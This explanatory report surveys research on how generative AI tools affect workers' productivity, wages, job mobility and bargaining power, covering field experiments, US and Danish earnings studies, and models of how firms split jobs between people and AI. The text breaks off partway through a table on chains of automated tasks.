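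The company brought in the tool mainly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21. It had few trainers and a limited budget, so members of the same team got access at different times and many agents never did. This let the researchers compare changes in agents' work after they got access with changes among agents still waiting. Managers chose who went first, which could bias the results if they favoured people who were about to improve anyway. But the estimated effects on chat times were almost the same when the researchers used each team's start date instead of each agent's.

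Access to the tool raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 15 percent, from about 2.0 to 2.3. Agents finished chats faster and handled more of them at once. Customer satisfaction and the share of problems solved hardly changed.

The effect varied widely between agents. The researchers ranked agents by their speed, success rate and customer satisfaction prior to getting the tool. With the tool, the bottom fifth solved 36 percent more problems per hour, while the top fifth solved no more than before and saw their success rate and customer satisfaction fall slightly. Less experienced agents also gained more. Agents with two months' experience and the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no tool.

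The tool's training probably explains much of this. Its makers used past chats from the company and gave extra weight to those of top performers. A novice therefore got suggestions based on what the best agents would write, while the best agents saw little that they didn't already know. After the tool arrived, the messages of weak and strong agents became more alike. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, their similarity rose from 0.55 to 0.61. That is a substantial change, considering that a strong agent's own messages from before and after scored only 0.67. (Changes in what customers asked about might account for some of it.)

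Agents also seem to have learned from the suggestions. When the software crashed, agents who had used it for three months still finished chats faster than they had before getting it. Only agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start showed this improvement. Outages were rare, so the estimates are noisy, but they suggest that novices had learned some of the experts' know-how.

### Professional writing

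For *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang ran an online experiment in January and February 2023. They recruited 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers, consultants and managers. Each did two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes, such as a press release, a short report or a delicate email. Between the tasks, a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and could use it for the second. Experienced people in the same occupations graded the work without knowing which group it came from.

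Access to ChatGPT cut the time taken by 40 percent and raised quality by 18 percent. In the group without it, people who wrote well the first time tended to do so again, and the correlation between first and second grades was 0.41. In the ChatGPT group the correlation was only 0.14. Weak writers gained one to two points on a seven-point scale and saved about ten minutes. Strong writers saved about as much time but got the same grades as before.

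Nearly everyone who used ChatGPT submitted its text with little or no editing, and their grades were no higher than those for raw ChatGPT output, so an improvement in weak writers' own skills does not explain why the gap narrowed. A worker who adds nothing to a chatbot's draft has very little bargaining power, no matter how much more she gets done in an hour.

Noy and Zhang had chosen generic tasks that anyone could describe in a short prompt, though, and real jobs often depend on knowledge the chatbot lacks. Two weeks after the experiment, about a third of the participants who weren't using ChatGPT at work said it wasn't useful in their job. Most of them said this was because their writing depended on details of their own company or its customers. Knowing those details makes workers harder to replace, like the clerk who was the only person who understood her firm's home-made ledger.

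### Consultants and programmers

A third early experiment tested what happens when the AI is bad at the task. Dell'Acqua and colleagues worked with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group and randomly gave them no AI, GPT-4, or GPT-4 with a short introduction to writing prompts. Some consultants developed ideas for a new product, which GPT-4 could help with. Others had to solve a business case by combining a spreadsheet with interview notes, which the researchers had designed so that the AI would tend to get it wrong. Business Data Solutions' *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), a summary of the study, gives these results:

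| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Product development, which suited the AI | AI users completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of 40% higher quality |
| Business case, which did not | 84.5% of consultants without AI got the right answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with AI |

Most consultants could solve the business case without AI, so many of those who got it wrong with GPT-4 would presumably have got it right on their own. Knowing when to distrust the AI is therefore a valuable skill, and it could keep experts hard to replace. But many of these consultants went wrong despite being highly trained. The tasks that AI gets wrong also change over time. *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026), from Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute, reports that a journal published the study in March 2026, two and a half years after the working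 paper. GPT-4's failure on this case in 2023 is weak evidence of what AI gets wrong now.

Some of the largest early gains were in programming. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Peng and others asked software engineers to write a simple web server in JavaScript. Engineers with GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code, finished about twice as fast as those without it. Writing one self-contained program is an easy test because the engineer doesn't have to fit her code into a large system that other people wrote.

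Productivity gains tend to be smaller in real workplaces than in such experiments. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues put the gains at 20 to 60 percent in controlled trials and 15 to 30 percent in field experiments. Gains were generally lower still in studies of firms that adopted AI outside an experiment.

### Where the saved time goes

In Gans and Goldfarb's O-ring model, workers gain from partial automation by spending the time it saves on their remaining tasks. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, could partly check this because Microsoft's software records how long people spend on email, documents and meetings. Microsoft ran the experiment between September 2023 and October 2024 with 7,137 office workers at 66 large firms. A randomly chosen half received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office programs, for six months.

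Workers who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email, or 31 percent less. The average reduction for everyone assigned to get Copilot, including people who hardly used it, was 1.3 hours. Regular users also grouped their email into fewer blocks, which gave them four more hours a week of uninterrupted time. They seem to have finished documents 5 to 25 percent faster, but the evidence for this is weaker.

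They did not spend significantly more time in Word or write more documents, and their time in meetings did not change. So the extra hours may have gone into better work, as the O-ring model assumes, into work outside these programs, or into a slower pace. It is unclear from the records which of these happened, because they do not include what people wrote.

Workers used Copilot in meetings more than anywhere else. A worker can change how she answers email on her own, but shortening a meeting requires everyone to agree, and the typical participant had only one close colleague with Copilot. In a companion paper, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), Dillon and colleagues also suggest that AI summaries could make meetings more useful, which might lead people to hold more of them.

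Hoffmann and colleagues studied programmers on open-source projects, which publish their code for anyone to use and improve. AI led these developers to spend more time coding and less managing projects, according to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues. Office workers, by contrast, spent less time on email, which AI had also made faster. The reason may be that there is only so much email to answer but always more code worth writing.

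How much a worker benefits may also depend on her employer. In the Copilot experiment, average use ranged from 6 percent of weeks at one firm to 75 percent at another. A worker's firm predicted her use of the tool much better than her earlier work habits did. Differences in training and management might explain the gap between firms, but Dillon and colleagues had no data on either.

### Do novices still gain most?

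Most of the more recent experiments also found that weaker workers gain more, but with some important exceptions. The largest experiment, reported in *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covered 5,940 customer service agents at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, all with less than a year in the job. For four weeks in early 2024, a randomly chosen half had an AI assistant, built on Alibaba's Qwen language models, that diagnosed the customer's problem and proposed a solution.

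On average the assistant made agents 7.9 percent faster at identifying the problem and raised customer ratings by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. It did not reduce the share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days. The researchers attribute this to the assistant helping agents communicate without giving them new powers to issue refunds or bend the rules.

The table gives the effects of access for five groups of agents, ranked by their customer ratings in the previous four weeks.

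| Agents' earlier ratings | Time to identify the problem | Customer rating |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | −6.4% | +0.81 |
| Second fifth | −10.4% | +0.19 |
| Middle fifth | −10.9% | +0.08 |
| Fourth fifth | −7.1% | No clear change |
| Highest fifth | −3.9% | −0.28 |

The best agents gave worse service with the assistant, according to their customers. More of their customers also came back with the same problem, often within ten minutes. Ni and colleagues found signs that when these agents used the assistant, they spent more time in other chats and took longer to reply to each customer. A tool that lets skilled agents handle more conversations at once may reduce the attention that made them good at their jobs.

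The effect sizes in the top and bottom groups are uncertain. The average agent had only about 30 ratings in the four weeks before the trial, so some agents were in the lowest group through bad luck and would have improved anyway. Comparing them with similar agents who had no assistant should remove this problem. Yet the five effects average about 0.16 if the unclear one counts as zero, which is four times the estimate for all agents together. Differences in the groups' numbers of rated chats might explain this, or luck may still be inflating the estimates for the top and bottom groups.

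Inexperience is different from a lack of education, and few workplace trials can study education because a firm tends to hire people with similar schooling. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and Galiani (*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, 2026) avoided this problem by recruiting 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 online. Participants solved a business problem with or without an AI assistant, then did another exercise without one. AI helped everyone, but it helped the less educated substantially more. Differences in education still affected how well people worked unaided and how effectively they used the tool.

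In some settings, the gains from AI depend on skill at using it. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, randomly assigned people to teach themselves a technical subject with either traditional materials or a language model. Neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted who gained from the model. The people who gained most were good at getting useful answers out of it and checking them, while those who were bad at this gained little or did worse. Giving participants a map of the subject's main concepts made results more equal. If employers can get the same effect with a standard procedure, skill with AI may not stay scarce for long.

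Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reviewed the evidence and found that, on simple tasks, AI tends to help novices more than experienced workers. Simple tasks here are ones with clear goals that need little background knowledge or coordination. The results for complex tasks are mixed. More than 70 percent of the experiments they reviewed used simple tasks, so the literature probably overstates how much AI would narrow the gap between novices and experienced workers in many professional jobs.

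Newer AI could change the pattern in either direction. The workplace trials here tested models from 2020 to 2024 as assistants, with a person in charge of each reply or document. Current models are far more capable and can work as agents, carrying out long tasks without someone approving every step. They might bring novices closer to experts by supplying more of the experts' judgement, or they might do the novice's whole job and leave only the expert who checks the result. We can't tell from the older trials which to expect, because the firms in them always needed someone to operate the tool.

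### What happens to the expert's pay?

Suppose an expert support agent produces $90,000 a year and could earn $50,000 elsewhere. If she left, the firm would replace her with a novice who produces $50,000 and earns $40,000, so the firm's outside option is worth $10,000. That leaves a surplus of $30,000 over the two outside options. She gets half of it, so she earns $65,000. The firm then introduces a tool that, as in the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, raises the novice's output by 36 percent and leaves the expert's unchanged.

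| Situation | Novice produces | Novice earns | Firm's outside option | Expert earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 50 | 40 | 10 | 65 |
| After, and novices' pay stays the same | 68 | 40 | 28 | 56 |
| After, and novices' pay rises | 68 | 48 | 20 | 60 |

The expert loses 9 although she is as productive as before. She loses less if novices get part of their own gain, because a replacement then costs the firm more. It is therefore in experts' own interest for novices to be well paid.

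How well this example fits a real firm depends on whether novices with the tool can take over the expert's hardest cases. In the customer support study, the tool shortened chats most for moderately unusual problems, by about 14 percent. It saved less time on the rarest problems and made no suggestions when it had too little training data. An agent who handles rare problems may therefore keep all of her leverage.

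A novice's bargaining power depends largely on whether she keeps the skill when she leaves. The support agents who still worked faster during outages had learned something that another employer might pay for, which would raise their outside option. The gains in the experiment by Cruces and colleagues seem to have depended more on having the assistant at hand. If a worker is only productive with her employer's software, another firm has no reason to pay her more unless it has similar software. Once every firm has it, it also makes every other novice who applies more productive. However, participants in that experiment were observed in a single session, while the support agents had months to learn.

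None of these experiments shows who benefited from the productivity gains. They measured output over periods from half an hour to several months, during which employers mostly did not change pay or job design. In the writing experiment, the researchers set the pay. Whitney Zhang told MIT News that the right policy could differ greatly depending on whether AI raises the wages of lower-paid workers or of people who already earn a lot.

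The customer support study has the most information about pay, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on individual agents' earnings. Agents got an hourly wage plus bonuses for meeting targets such as chats per hour. Managers estimated that bonuses made up 20 to 40 percent of take-home pay and thought the tool might have increased those bonuses. They also warned that firms commonly raise the targets when too many agents meet them. If that happened, novices could end up working faster for the same pay.

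The firm could also use the productivity gain to employ fewer people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that it could have answered the same number of questions with 12 percent fewer hours of work. They point out that better service might instead lead customers to ask for help more often. They did not track the firm's hiring.

### Were the experts paid for what they taught the AI?

The best support agents supplied much of the know-how that made their colleagues more productive. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe wages and performance bonuses but no payment for this contribution. The bonuses would not have rewarded it indirectly, since the tool didn't raise the top agents' own output. If a bonus depends on outperforming colleagues, the top agents might have earned less as the others caught up.

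An expert in this position has a weak claim to the value of what she has already taught the AI, because the firm keeps her chats and can go on using them after she resigns. She can still withhold new ideas, but these are worth most where products change quickly and old advice goes out of date. This firm's products and customers' questions were fairly stable.

Losing those ideas may also hurt the firm. Top agents followed more of the tool's suggestions over time, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their chats. If they stop working out their own answers, later versions of the tool will have fewer good new examples to learn from. Brynjolfsson and colleagues saw no decline in the tool during their study, but suggest firms may need to pay people for contributing to its training. A manager told them that some contact centres already have their best agents review the AI's suggestions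 and write better ones. This makes teaching the AI a recognised task, so agents can at least ask to be paid for it.

Other experts sell their knowledge directly to AI developers. An article by the journalist Josh Dzieza, excerpted by Longreads, describes contractors who write training data for AI, including a playwright making $10,000 a month. Unlike the support agents, these contractors can agree on a price before handing over their knowledge. But they compete with everyone else who has the same expertise, and each job lasts only until the AI has learned what they were hired to teach.

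## What has happened to pay and job mobility since 2022?

The field experiments provide little evidence on pay, so the evidence comes from employer surveys, job advertisements and official earnings records. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, pay in American jobs with high exposure to generative AI has fallen relative to pay in less exposed jobs, and people in the exposed jobs have changed employers less often. But Danish workers who use chatbots probably earn the same as they would have without them.

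### Exposed jobs in the United States

*The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) compares how pay changed after ChatGPT's release in jobs with different exposure scores. It uses scores from Eloundou and colleagues and covers industries that do a lot of office work, such as finance, information and professional services. Pay in more and less exposed jobs had followed similar trends from 2018 to 2022, so a gap that opened afterwards might be due to AI.

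The data come from two sources. A federal survey of employers gives the median hourly pay of everyone in an occupation and industry, up to 2025. Revelio, a company that compiles online professional profiles and job advertisements, has data on individual firms up to June 2026. Its figures for advertised pay come directly from the advertisements, while those for starting pay are estimates that also draw on pay-sharing websites, visa applications and a household survey.

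The table compares a job at the 90th percentile of exposure with one at the 10th.

| Measure of pay, after inflation | Change relative to the less exposed job | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Median pay of all workers | −4.9% | 2025 |
| Advertised pay | −8.7% | 2026 |
| Starting pay in new positions | −10.8% | 2026 |

These are relative changes, so they can occur without anyone's pay falling. For example, if pay in the less exposed job rose by 6 percent, a relative fall of 4.9 percent means that pay in the more exposed job rose by just under 1 percent.

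In the federal data, Azar and colleagues compared occupations within the same industry and year. In the Revelio data, they compared jobs within the same firm and year, such as a bank's accountants and security guards, and also allowed for changes in each metropolitan area. A slump in banking would therefore look like an effect of AI only if it hit the accountants harder than the guards. Many exposed jobs are also easy to do from home, but controlling for this made little difference to the results.

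The direction of the change is more certain than its size. The researchers gave some jobs in the federal data extra weight to make more and less exposed jobs comparable. Without this weighting, the estimate is only about a quarter as large. Changes in advertised pay are also hard to interpret, because the mix of advertisements that list pay changed after New York City, California and Washington state began requiring pay ranges between November 2022 and January 2023.

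The fall in pay also seems a little early to be the result of automation. Starting pay had already fallen by about 4 percent in relative terms by 2023, when few firms could have reorganised work around chatbots. Employers may have used the mere prospect of AI as leverage, or demand for office workers may have cooled for other reasons after the post-pandemic hiring boom.

Azar and colleagues found no detectable change in employment, but their estimate is very imprecise, and for 2025 it is compatible with anything from a relative fall of about 22 percent to a rise of about 16 percent. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, used the same federal survey to study white-collar occupations in all industries and found that employment grew more slowly in the more exposed occupations. This link was about two and a half times as strong in 2022–2025 as in 2019–2022, but not significantly stronger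 than in 2016–2019. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that firms cut exposed workers' pay instead of their jobs.

### Who lost most

Starting pay fell most in junior positions:

| New positions | Relative change in starting pay by 2026 |
|---|---|
| Junior | −7.5% |
| Mid-level | −3.2% |
| Senior | −1.8% (not statistically significant) |
| All | −10.8% |

Average pay across all positions fell by more than pay at any of the three levels. One possible reason is that new positions in exposed work shifted towards the lower ranks, which pay less. Differences between the samples may also contribute, and the overall figure includes top executives. So 10.8 percent probably overstates how much less a newcomer at a given rank now earns.

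Pay fell for junior workers in every age group, with the largest estimated fall among those over 40, so being junior mattered more than being young. Older junior workers may find it harder than younger ones to move into a different kind of work, though Azar and colleagues could not test this.

Workers with AI skills seem to earn more, at least while those skills are scarce. New hires who listed generative AI skills on their profiles had starting pay about 8 to 9 percent higher than others in the same kind of job at the same firm. But starting pay fell in jobs where more workers listed such skills. These are only correlations, and better-paid people may be more likely to list their skills.

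### Fewer moves between employers

Workers in exposed jobs also became less likely to leave. The table again compares the 90th and 10th percentiles of exposure, averaged over the years since ChatGPT's release.

| Share of workers each year who | Change in percentage points | Change relative to the earlier average |
|---|---|---|
| Leave their employer | −3.0 | −18.6% |
| Start another job within 90 days | −2.8 | −28.8% |
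| Leave and start no job within 90 days | −0.2 (not statistically significant) | −3.9% |

Nearly all of the decline was in moves directly from one job to another. This suggests that workers' outside options have worsened, which in the bargaining formula lowers a worker's pay even if she never tries to leave.

People might also stay in their jobs because the work has become more pleasant. If AI takes over the dull tasks, an employer could offer lower pay without losing staff. That would produce the same combination of lower pay and fewer departures, but without making workers worse off. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, suggest a similar reason why chatbot users in Denmark have not had raises.

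### Have employers gained monopsony power?

When workers can easily find other jobs, a firm that pays slightly less than its rivals loses a lot of staff. The separation elasticity measures how strongly departures respond to pay. An elasticity of −5 means that 1 percent lower pay raises departures by 5 percent.

Suppose 20 of a firm's 100 analysts leave each year. With an elasticity of −5, two more would leave each year after a 2 percent pay cut. With an elasticity of −3, about one more would. Economists treat a weak response as a sign of monopsony power because the firm can hold pay down without losing many workers.

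The drop in job moves lowers the elasticity only if pay also makes less difference to who leaves. If everyone became half as likely to leave, whatever their pay, a pay cut would still raise departures by the same percentage.

Firms sometimes raise pay because people are leaving, which would distort a simple comparison of pay and departures. Azar and colleagues therefore used only the part of a firm's advertised pay that reflects how generously it pays in other occupations. They found that departures became less responsive to pay after ChatGPT's release, with the largest change in the most exposed jobs.

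They then used a standard formula to convert the elasticities into the gap between what an additional worker adds to revenue and what she earns, as a share of her pay:

gap = 1 / (2 × size of the separation elasticity)

The 2 comes from assuming that pay affects recruitment as strongly as it affects departures. The last column of the table shows the change in pay that the wider gap would have caused if the value workers add had stayed the same.

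| Exposure of the job | Elasticity before | Elasticity after | Gap before | Gap after | Implied change in pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | −1.87 | −1.36 | 27% | 37% | −7% |
| Middle fifth | −2.29 | −1.44 | 22% | 35% | −10% |
| Highest fifth | −5.16 | −2.95 | 10% | 17% | −6% |

Azar and colleagues emphasise that the gap grew by 75 percent in the most exposed jobs and by 38 percent in the least exposed. But the gap started out much smaller in the most exposed jobs, so it grew by fewer percentage points there. On these figures, greater monopsony power would have lowered pay by about as much in the least exposed jobs as in the most exposed, so it cannot explain why pay in exposed jobs fell relative to pay elsewhere.

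The formula is only a benchmark. It assumes, for instance, that employers set pay without bargaining, and Azar and colleagues call the gaps illustrative. Because the decline occurred at every level of exposure, it looks at least partly like a general cooling of the labour market. Workers were unusually willing to leave for better pay during the hiring boom after the pandemic, so some of the decline may be a return to normal.

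Even the larger fall in exposed jobs has several possible causes. Firms may want fewer people for tasks that AI can do, or may have become choosier in hiring. Workers may also struggle to move into less exposed occupations. The study cannot distinguish between these causes. Any of them would weaken workers' outside options, even if employers had gained no new way to hold down pay.

### Chatbot users in Denmark

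Exposure scores don't show who uses AI. In late 2024 Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces. The workers were in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers, office clerks and teachers. The researchers linked the answers to official records of monthly earnings and hours up to December 2024.

By then, chatbots had changed how people worked. About 43 percent of employers encouraged workers to use them, and only 6 percent banned them. Where employers encouraged chatbots, bought a company version and trained staff, 93 percent of workers had used one at work and 28 percent used one every day. Of users, 85 percent said they spent the time they saved on other tasks.

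Some had also taken on new tasks. This was true of about 17 percent of chatbot users at workplaces that promoted chatbots, compared with 8 percent of users elsewhere. Marketing staff prompted chatbots for copy, software developers adapted coding assistants to their projects, and lawyers wrote rules for using AI. Some people who didn't use chatbots also had new work, such as teachers who had to look out for homework written by AI.

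Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours after ChatGPT's release, and could rule out average effects of more than 2 percent in either direction. Chatbot users earned more than similar non-users, by 9 percent if their employer encouraged chatbots and 4 percent if not, but these gaps existed before ChatGPT. Even workers who said they saved over an hour a day earned no more as a result.

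These workers may have overestimated the time they saved. Another explanation is that anyone who replaced them could use the same chatbot. In the bargaining formula, the firm's outside option may then rise as much as the worker's output, leaving her pay unchanged.

Danish employees who used chatbots were more likely than non-users to have changed occupation. The earnings of users who changed occupation grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employees. This may be because chatbots helped them into jobs they previously lacked the expertise for. But most of the comparison group stayed in the same occupation, and people often switch because the new job pays more. People new to a job may also use chatbots more because they have more questions.

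### Why the two countries look different

The American and Danish studies ask different questions:

| | United States | Denmark |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | More exposed jobs with less exposed jobs | Chatbot users with non-users in the same exposed occupations |
| Main measure of pay | Pay offered to new hires | Earnings of the same people over time |
| Latest data | June 2026 | December 2024 |

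Suppose AI lowers every accountant's pay by 5 percent because employers have more people to choose from. Accountants who never use a chatbot lose as much as those who use one daily, so comparing the two groups shows no effect. The full 5 percent would show up in a comparison with security guards, if AI hasn't changed their pay. The Danish method also misses pay that employers hold down by threatening to use AI, if employers make that threat whether or not they have adopted it.

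Humlum and Vestergaard looked for such wider effects. The 11 occupations kept a steady share of about 20 percent of all Danish hours and earnings. But a 5 percent fall in their pay relative to other occupations would only lower their share of earnings to about 19 percent, so this check is much less sensitive than the comparison of users and non-users. Among non-users, 99.5 percent said that chatbots had not affected their earnings, though it is hard for workers to notice a raise they would have got without AI.

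Differences between new hires and existing staff probably matter too. Employers can lower the pay they advertise much more easily than they can cut the pay of existing staff. In the American data, the relative fall is about twice as large for new positions as for all workers. The Danish study follows the same people from before ChatGPT's release, so it provides little evidence on pay offers to newcomers.

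Differences in how the two countries set pay are a less convincing explanation. Danish teachers have centrally negotiated pay, while software developers and marketing staff negotiate individually. Chatbot use had no clear effect on pay in any of these occupations, though the estimates for single occupations are imprecise. Danish firms can also hire and fire about as easily as American ones. Collective agreements might still have protected pay for a whole occupation, but a comparison of users with non-users wouldn't show that.

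The American data are more recent than the Danish data, but that explains only part of the difference in results. Relative pay in exposed American jobs had already fallen by 2024, although the fall in starting pay more than doubled over the next two years. A Danish study of 2026 earnings could well find a larger effect.

### Which skills and tasks lost value?

A change in average pay can hide larger changes in what employers pay for. *Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026) studied this with US survey data up to June 2026, comparing the quarter of workers in the most exposed occupations, such as lawyers and software developers, with the quarter in the least exposed, such as truck drivers and waiters.

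Before ChatGPT, each additional year of schooling went with about 7.5 percent higher pay in the exposed occupations. Afterwards this fell to about 6.9 percent, while it barely changed in the others. The researchers explain this by distinguishing knowledge that people can write down from judgement that they gain through practice. In their model, pay depends on

F(E + M, T)

where E is the written-down knowledge a worker has, M is the knowledge AI supplies, and T is judgement from practice. If a worker goes from 10 to 11 units of E without AI, the total rises by 10 percent. If AI supplies another 10 units, the same step takes the total from 20 to 21, a rise of only 5 percent. Schooling therefore adds less to pay, even if AI makes educated workers more productive.

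In exposed occupations, the pay gain from an additional year of experience also grew for workers early in their careers and shrank for those with more than about 18 years' experience. As a result, a new entrant's pay fell by almost 3 percent relative to that of a colleague with 18 years' experience and the same schooling. This fits the larger losses that Azar and colleagues found among junior workers.

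These results are less secure than those on overall pay. The early-career change is much weaker with Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores. The fall in the value of schooling nearly disappears under one way of treating very high earnings, although Levy Yeyati and colleagues give good reasons to prefer another. They also found a similar fall when they compared two groups of low-exposure occupations, where the value of schooling had been converging since before ChatGPT.

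Levy Yeyati and colleagues point out that such changes can coexist with the Danish results, because gains for some workers can offset losses for others. But in their own estimates, the gains and losses don't cancel out for graduates. A worker in an exposed occupation with 16 years of schooling and 15 years' experience earned about 3 percent less than the trend in other occupations would imply.

Pay and employment may also depend on whether people produce work or check it. Gan used a language model to score every task in O\*NET on a scale from execution, such as drafting a report, to evaluation, such as auditing one. From 2019 to 2025, white-collar occupations with more execution had slower employment growth but faster growth in average pay. Among white-collar occupations, the share of tasks that AI can do had no significant link with pay growth.

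Execution could have become scarcer and more valuable, or lower-paid workers may have left first, as perhaps some accounting clerks did. AI is unlikely to be the main cause, because employment in execution-heavy occupations has grown more slowly since at least 2012, and Gan found no break in this pattern after 2022.

In *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks* (Washington Center for Equitable Growth), Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns (2025) separate uses of Claude that automate a task from uses that help a person do it. They report that 1 percent more automating use is associated with 2.3 percent lower hourly pay, while 1 percent more assisting use is associated with 2.5 percent higher pay. When both kinds are combined, 1 percent more use is associated with 0.5 percent higher pay.

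These figures show which jobs paid well in 2024, not how pay changed. Professors and software developers use Claude a lot, mostly for assistance, but they earned good salaries long before it existed. The two larger figures are also implausible as effects of AI, since they would mean that 10 percent more assisting use raises pay by about 27 percent. They are probably so large because occupations with a lot of one kind of use tend to have a lot of the other, which makes it hard to estimate each kind's link to pay separately.

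### Pay and bargaining power

Pay for work exposed to AI in the United States has probably fallen relative to pay for other work since 2022, especially for people starting junior jobs. Two sources of pay data in the study by Azar and colleagues support this, as does the household survey that Levy Yeyati and colleagues used. The size of the fall and how much of it AI caused are much less certain. The Danish results are good evidence that using a chatbot had not changed a worker's own pay by the end of 2024, but only weak evidence about how AI affects pay across an occupation.

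Lower relative pay is not in itself evidence of weaker bargaining power. If AI makes an analyst's remaining work less valuable, her pay can fall even if her share of the surplus and her outside option stay the same. The drop in moves between employers is better evidence, because it suggests that exposed workers have fewer good offers to bargain with. There is weaker evidence that employers have gained extra power over exposed workers in particular, because the separation elasticity also fell in less exposed jobs.

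None of these studies of generative AI measures both the value workers add and what they earn, so they cannot show whether exposed workers now get a smaller share of what they produce. Byambasuren measured both in a study of industrial robots in German factories.

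## How do firms redraw jobs and ranks when some tasks are automated?

A firm that automates two of an accountant's five tasks has to decide who does the other three. It can leave them with her, give them to a lower-paid worker, or add them to a colleague's job. This decision affects her bargaining power because it determines what a replacement would have to know. Most studies of pay miss it because they treat an occupation as the same job before and after AI.

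### Weak and strong bundles

In *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) model a job with two tasks. AI can either help the worker with one task or do it alone while a person does the other. The firm splits the job between AI and a person if the tasks are cheap to separate (a weak bundle). If they are not (a strong bundle), AI only helps the worker.

Suppose each client of an accounting practice needs two hours of bookkeeping and two hours of advice. AI that helps with the bookkeeping cuts it to one hour. If AI does all of the bookkeeping, the accountant saves both hours but then has to familiarize herself with accounts she has never looked at.

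| Arrangement | Hours per client | Clients per 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4 | 10 |
| AI helps her with the bookkeeping | 3 | 13.3 |
| AI does the bookkeeping, and catching up takes half an hour | 2.5 | 16 |
| AI does the bookkeeping, and catching up takes two hours | 4 | 10 |

Ignoring the price of the software, the firm should split the job only if catching up takes less than an hour. If catching up takes two hours, splitting the job is not worthwhile even if the AI does the bookkeeping flawlessly.

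Garicano gives three reasons in his newsletter, Silicon Continent, why separating a job's tasks is costly. First, firms often can't tell in advance which tasks a customer will need. A call about a simple bug may uncover a much harder problem with the account. A manager at a Chinese customer service company told Wu that separating routine from delicate work would mean "frequent switches between the AI and human modes", which would cost too much. Second, some tasks belong together because doing one makes a person better at another, as with the accountant's bookkeeping and advice. Third, if AI drafts a document that a person signs, it is hard to say who caused a mistake, so clients and regulators want one person to answer for the whole document.

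Garicano and colleagues predict that automation reduces the demand for labour in a weak bundle if customers respond weakly enough to lower prices. In the example, if splitting the job takes up half an hour, the practice needs fewer accountants unless it gets at least 60 percent more clients. Noahpinion's *Salarymen, specialists, and small businesses* interprets the prediction as one about timing, in which these jobs start to decline only when AI has become very productive.

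In the model, a strong bundle protects jobs and the workers' share of revenue, but not completely. When AI only helps with the bookkeeping, hours per client still fall from four to three, so a practice that finds no new clients would need a quarter fewer accountants, even though the job is not split up.

The prediction for pay in weak bundles is less clear. In a talk summarised in Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), Garicano described unbundling, rather than automation, as the real threat to workers. If coordination becomes easier, so little of a job may be left that many people can do it, and rents collapse. Yet his own example of a weak bundle, the American travel agent, turned out differently. Online booking took over most of what travel agents did, and their employment is more than 60 percent below its peak around 2000. But average weekly earnings at travel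 agencies rose from 87 percent of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99 percent in 2025, as the remaining agents moved into planning expensive trips. Some of that rise may only reflect lower-paid agents leaving, as with the accounting clerks, but evidently not just anyone could do the work that remained.

### Why are there still radiologists?

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because within five or perhaps ten years AI would read scans better than they could. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) reports that the American College of Radiology now lists more than 500 AI imaging products cleared by the US regulator. Yet the US is short of radiologists. Their number has grown by 17 percent since 2016, according to *Three Ways to Think About AI and Jobs*, and their average salary has risen from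 about $350,000 to $570,000, before adjusting for inflation.

Garicano considers radiology a strong bundle of tasks. Radiologists compare scans with the patient's history, decide what is urgent, advise other doctors and sign the report. A radiologist who has spoken to the patient also reads the scan better than one who sees only the image. Combining a machine's reading with hers is difficult. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes CheXpert, a scan-reading system that could not discuss a case. When its reading differed from a radiologist's, she could only accept or overrule it.

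But Ben West (2025) points out in *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs* that the law also bars patients from using AI in place of a human radiologist. An ageing population increases the demand for scans too. So the profession's growth does not show that its tasks are inseparable, and it is weak evidence about jobs without such laws.

How long a radiologist keeps her bargaining power depends on which of these explanations is right. A law protects her until legislators repeal it, while her knowledge of the patient protects her only until the AI has the same information and can use it as well as she does.

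A hospital could also keep its radiologists but change what they do. In his essay *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans imagines a hospital where AI reads the images. The hospital could create one broad clinical job that combines advising doctors with overseeing the AI, or it could leave the advice to a senior clinician and hire a specialist to monitor the system. A skill that hardly mattered before, such as noticing when the software has become unreliable, might then determine someone's pay.

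### Chains of tasks

Handing work back and forth between people and AI takes time, so firms have a reason to automate neighbouring steps together. In the model by Demirer and colleagues, a person checks only the last step of a chain and has the AI start again if the result is wrong. The time this takes her on average is

time to check the last step / (q_1 × q_2 × … × q_n)

where q_1 to q_n are the AI's chances of succeeding at each step.

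Demirer and colleagues give an example with three consecutive steps. Here are their numbers, read as minutes:

| Step | Time by hand | Time to check one AI attempt | AI's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% |
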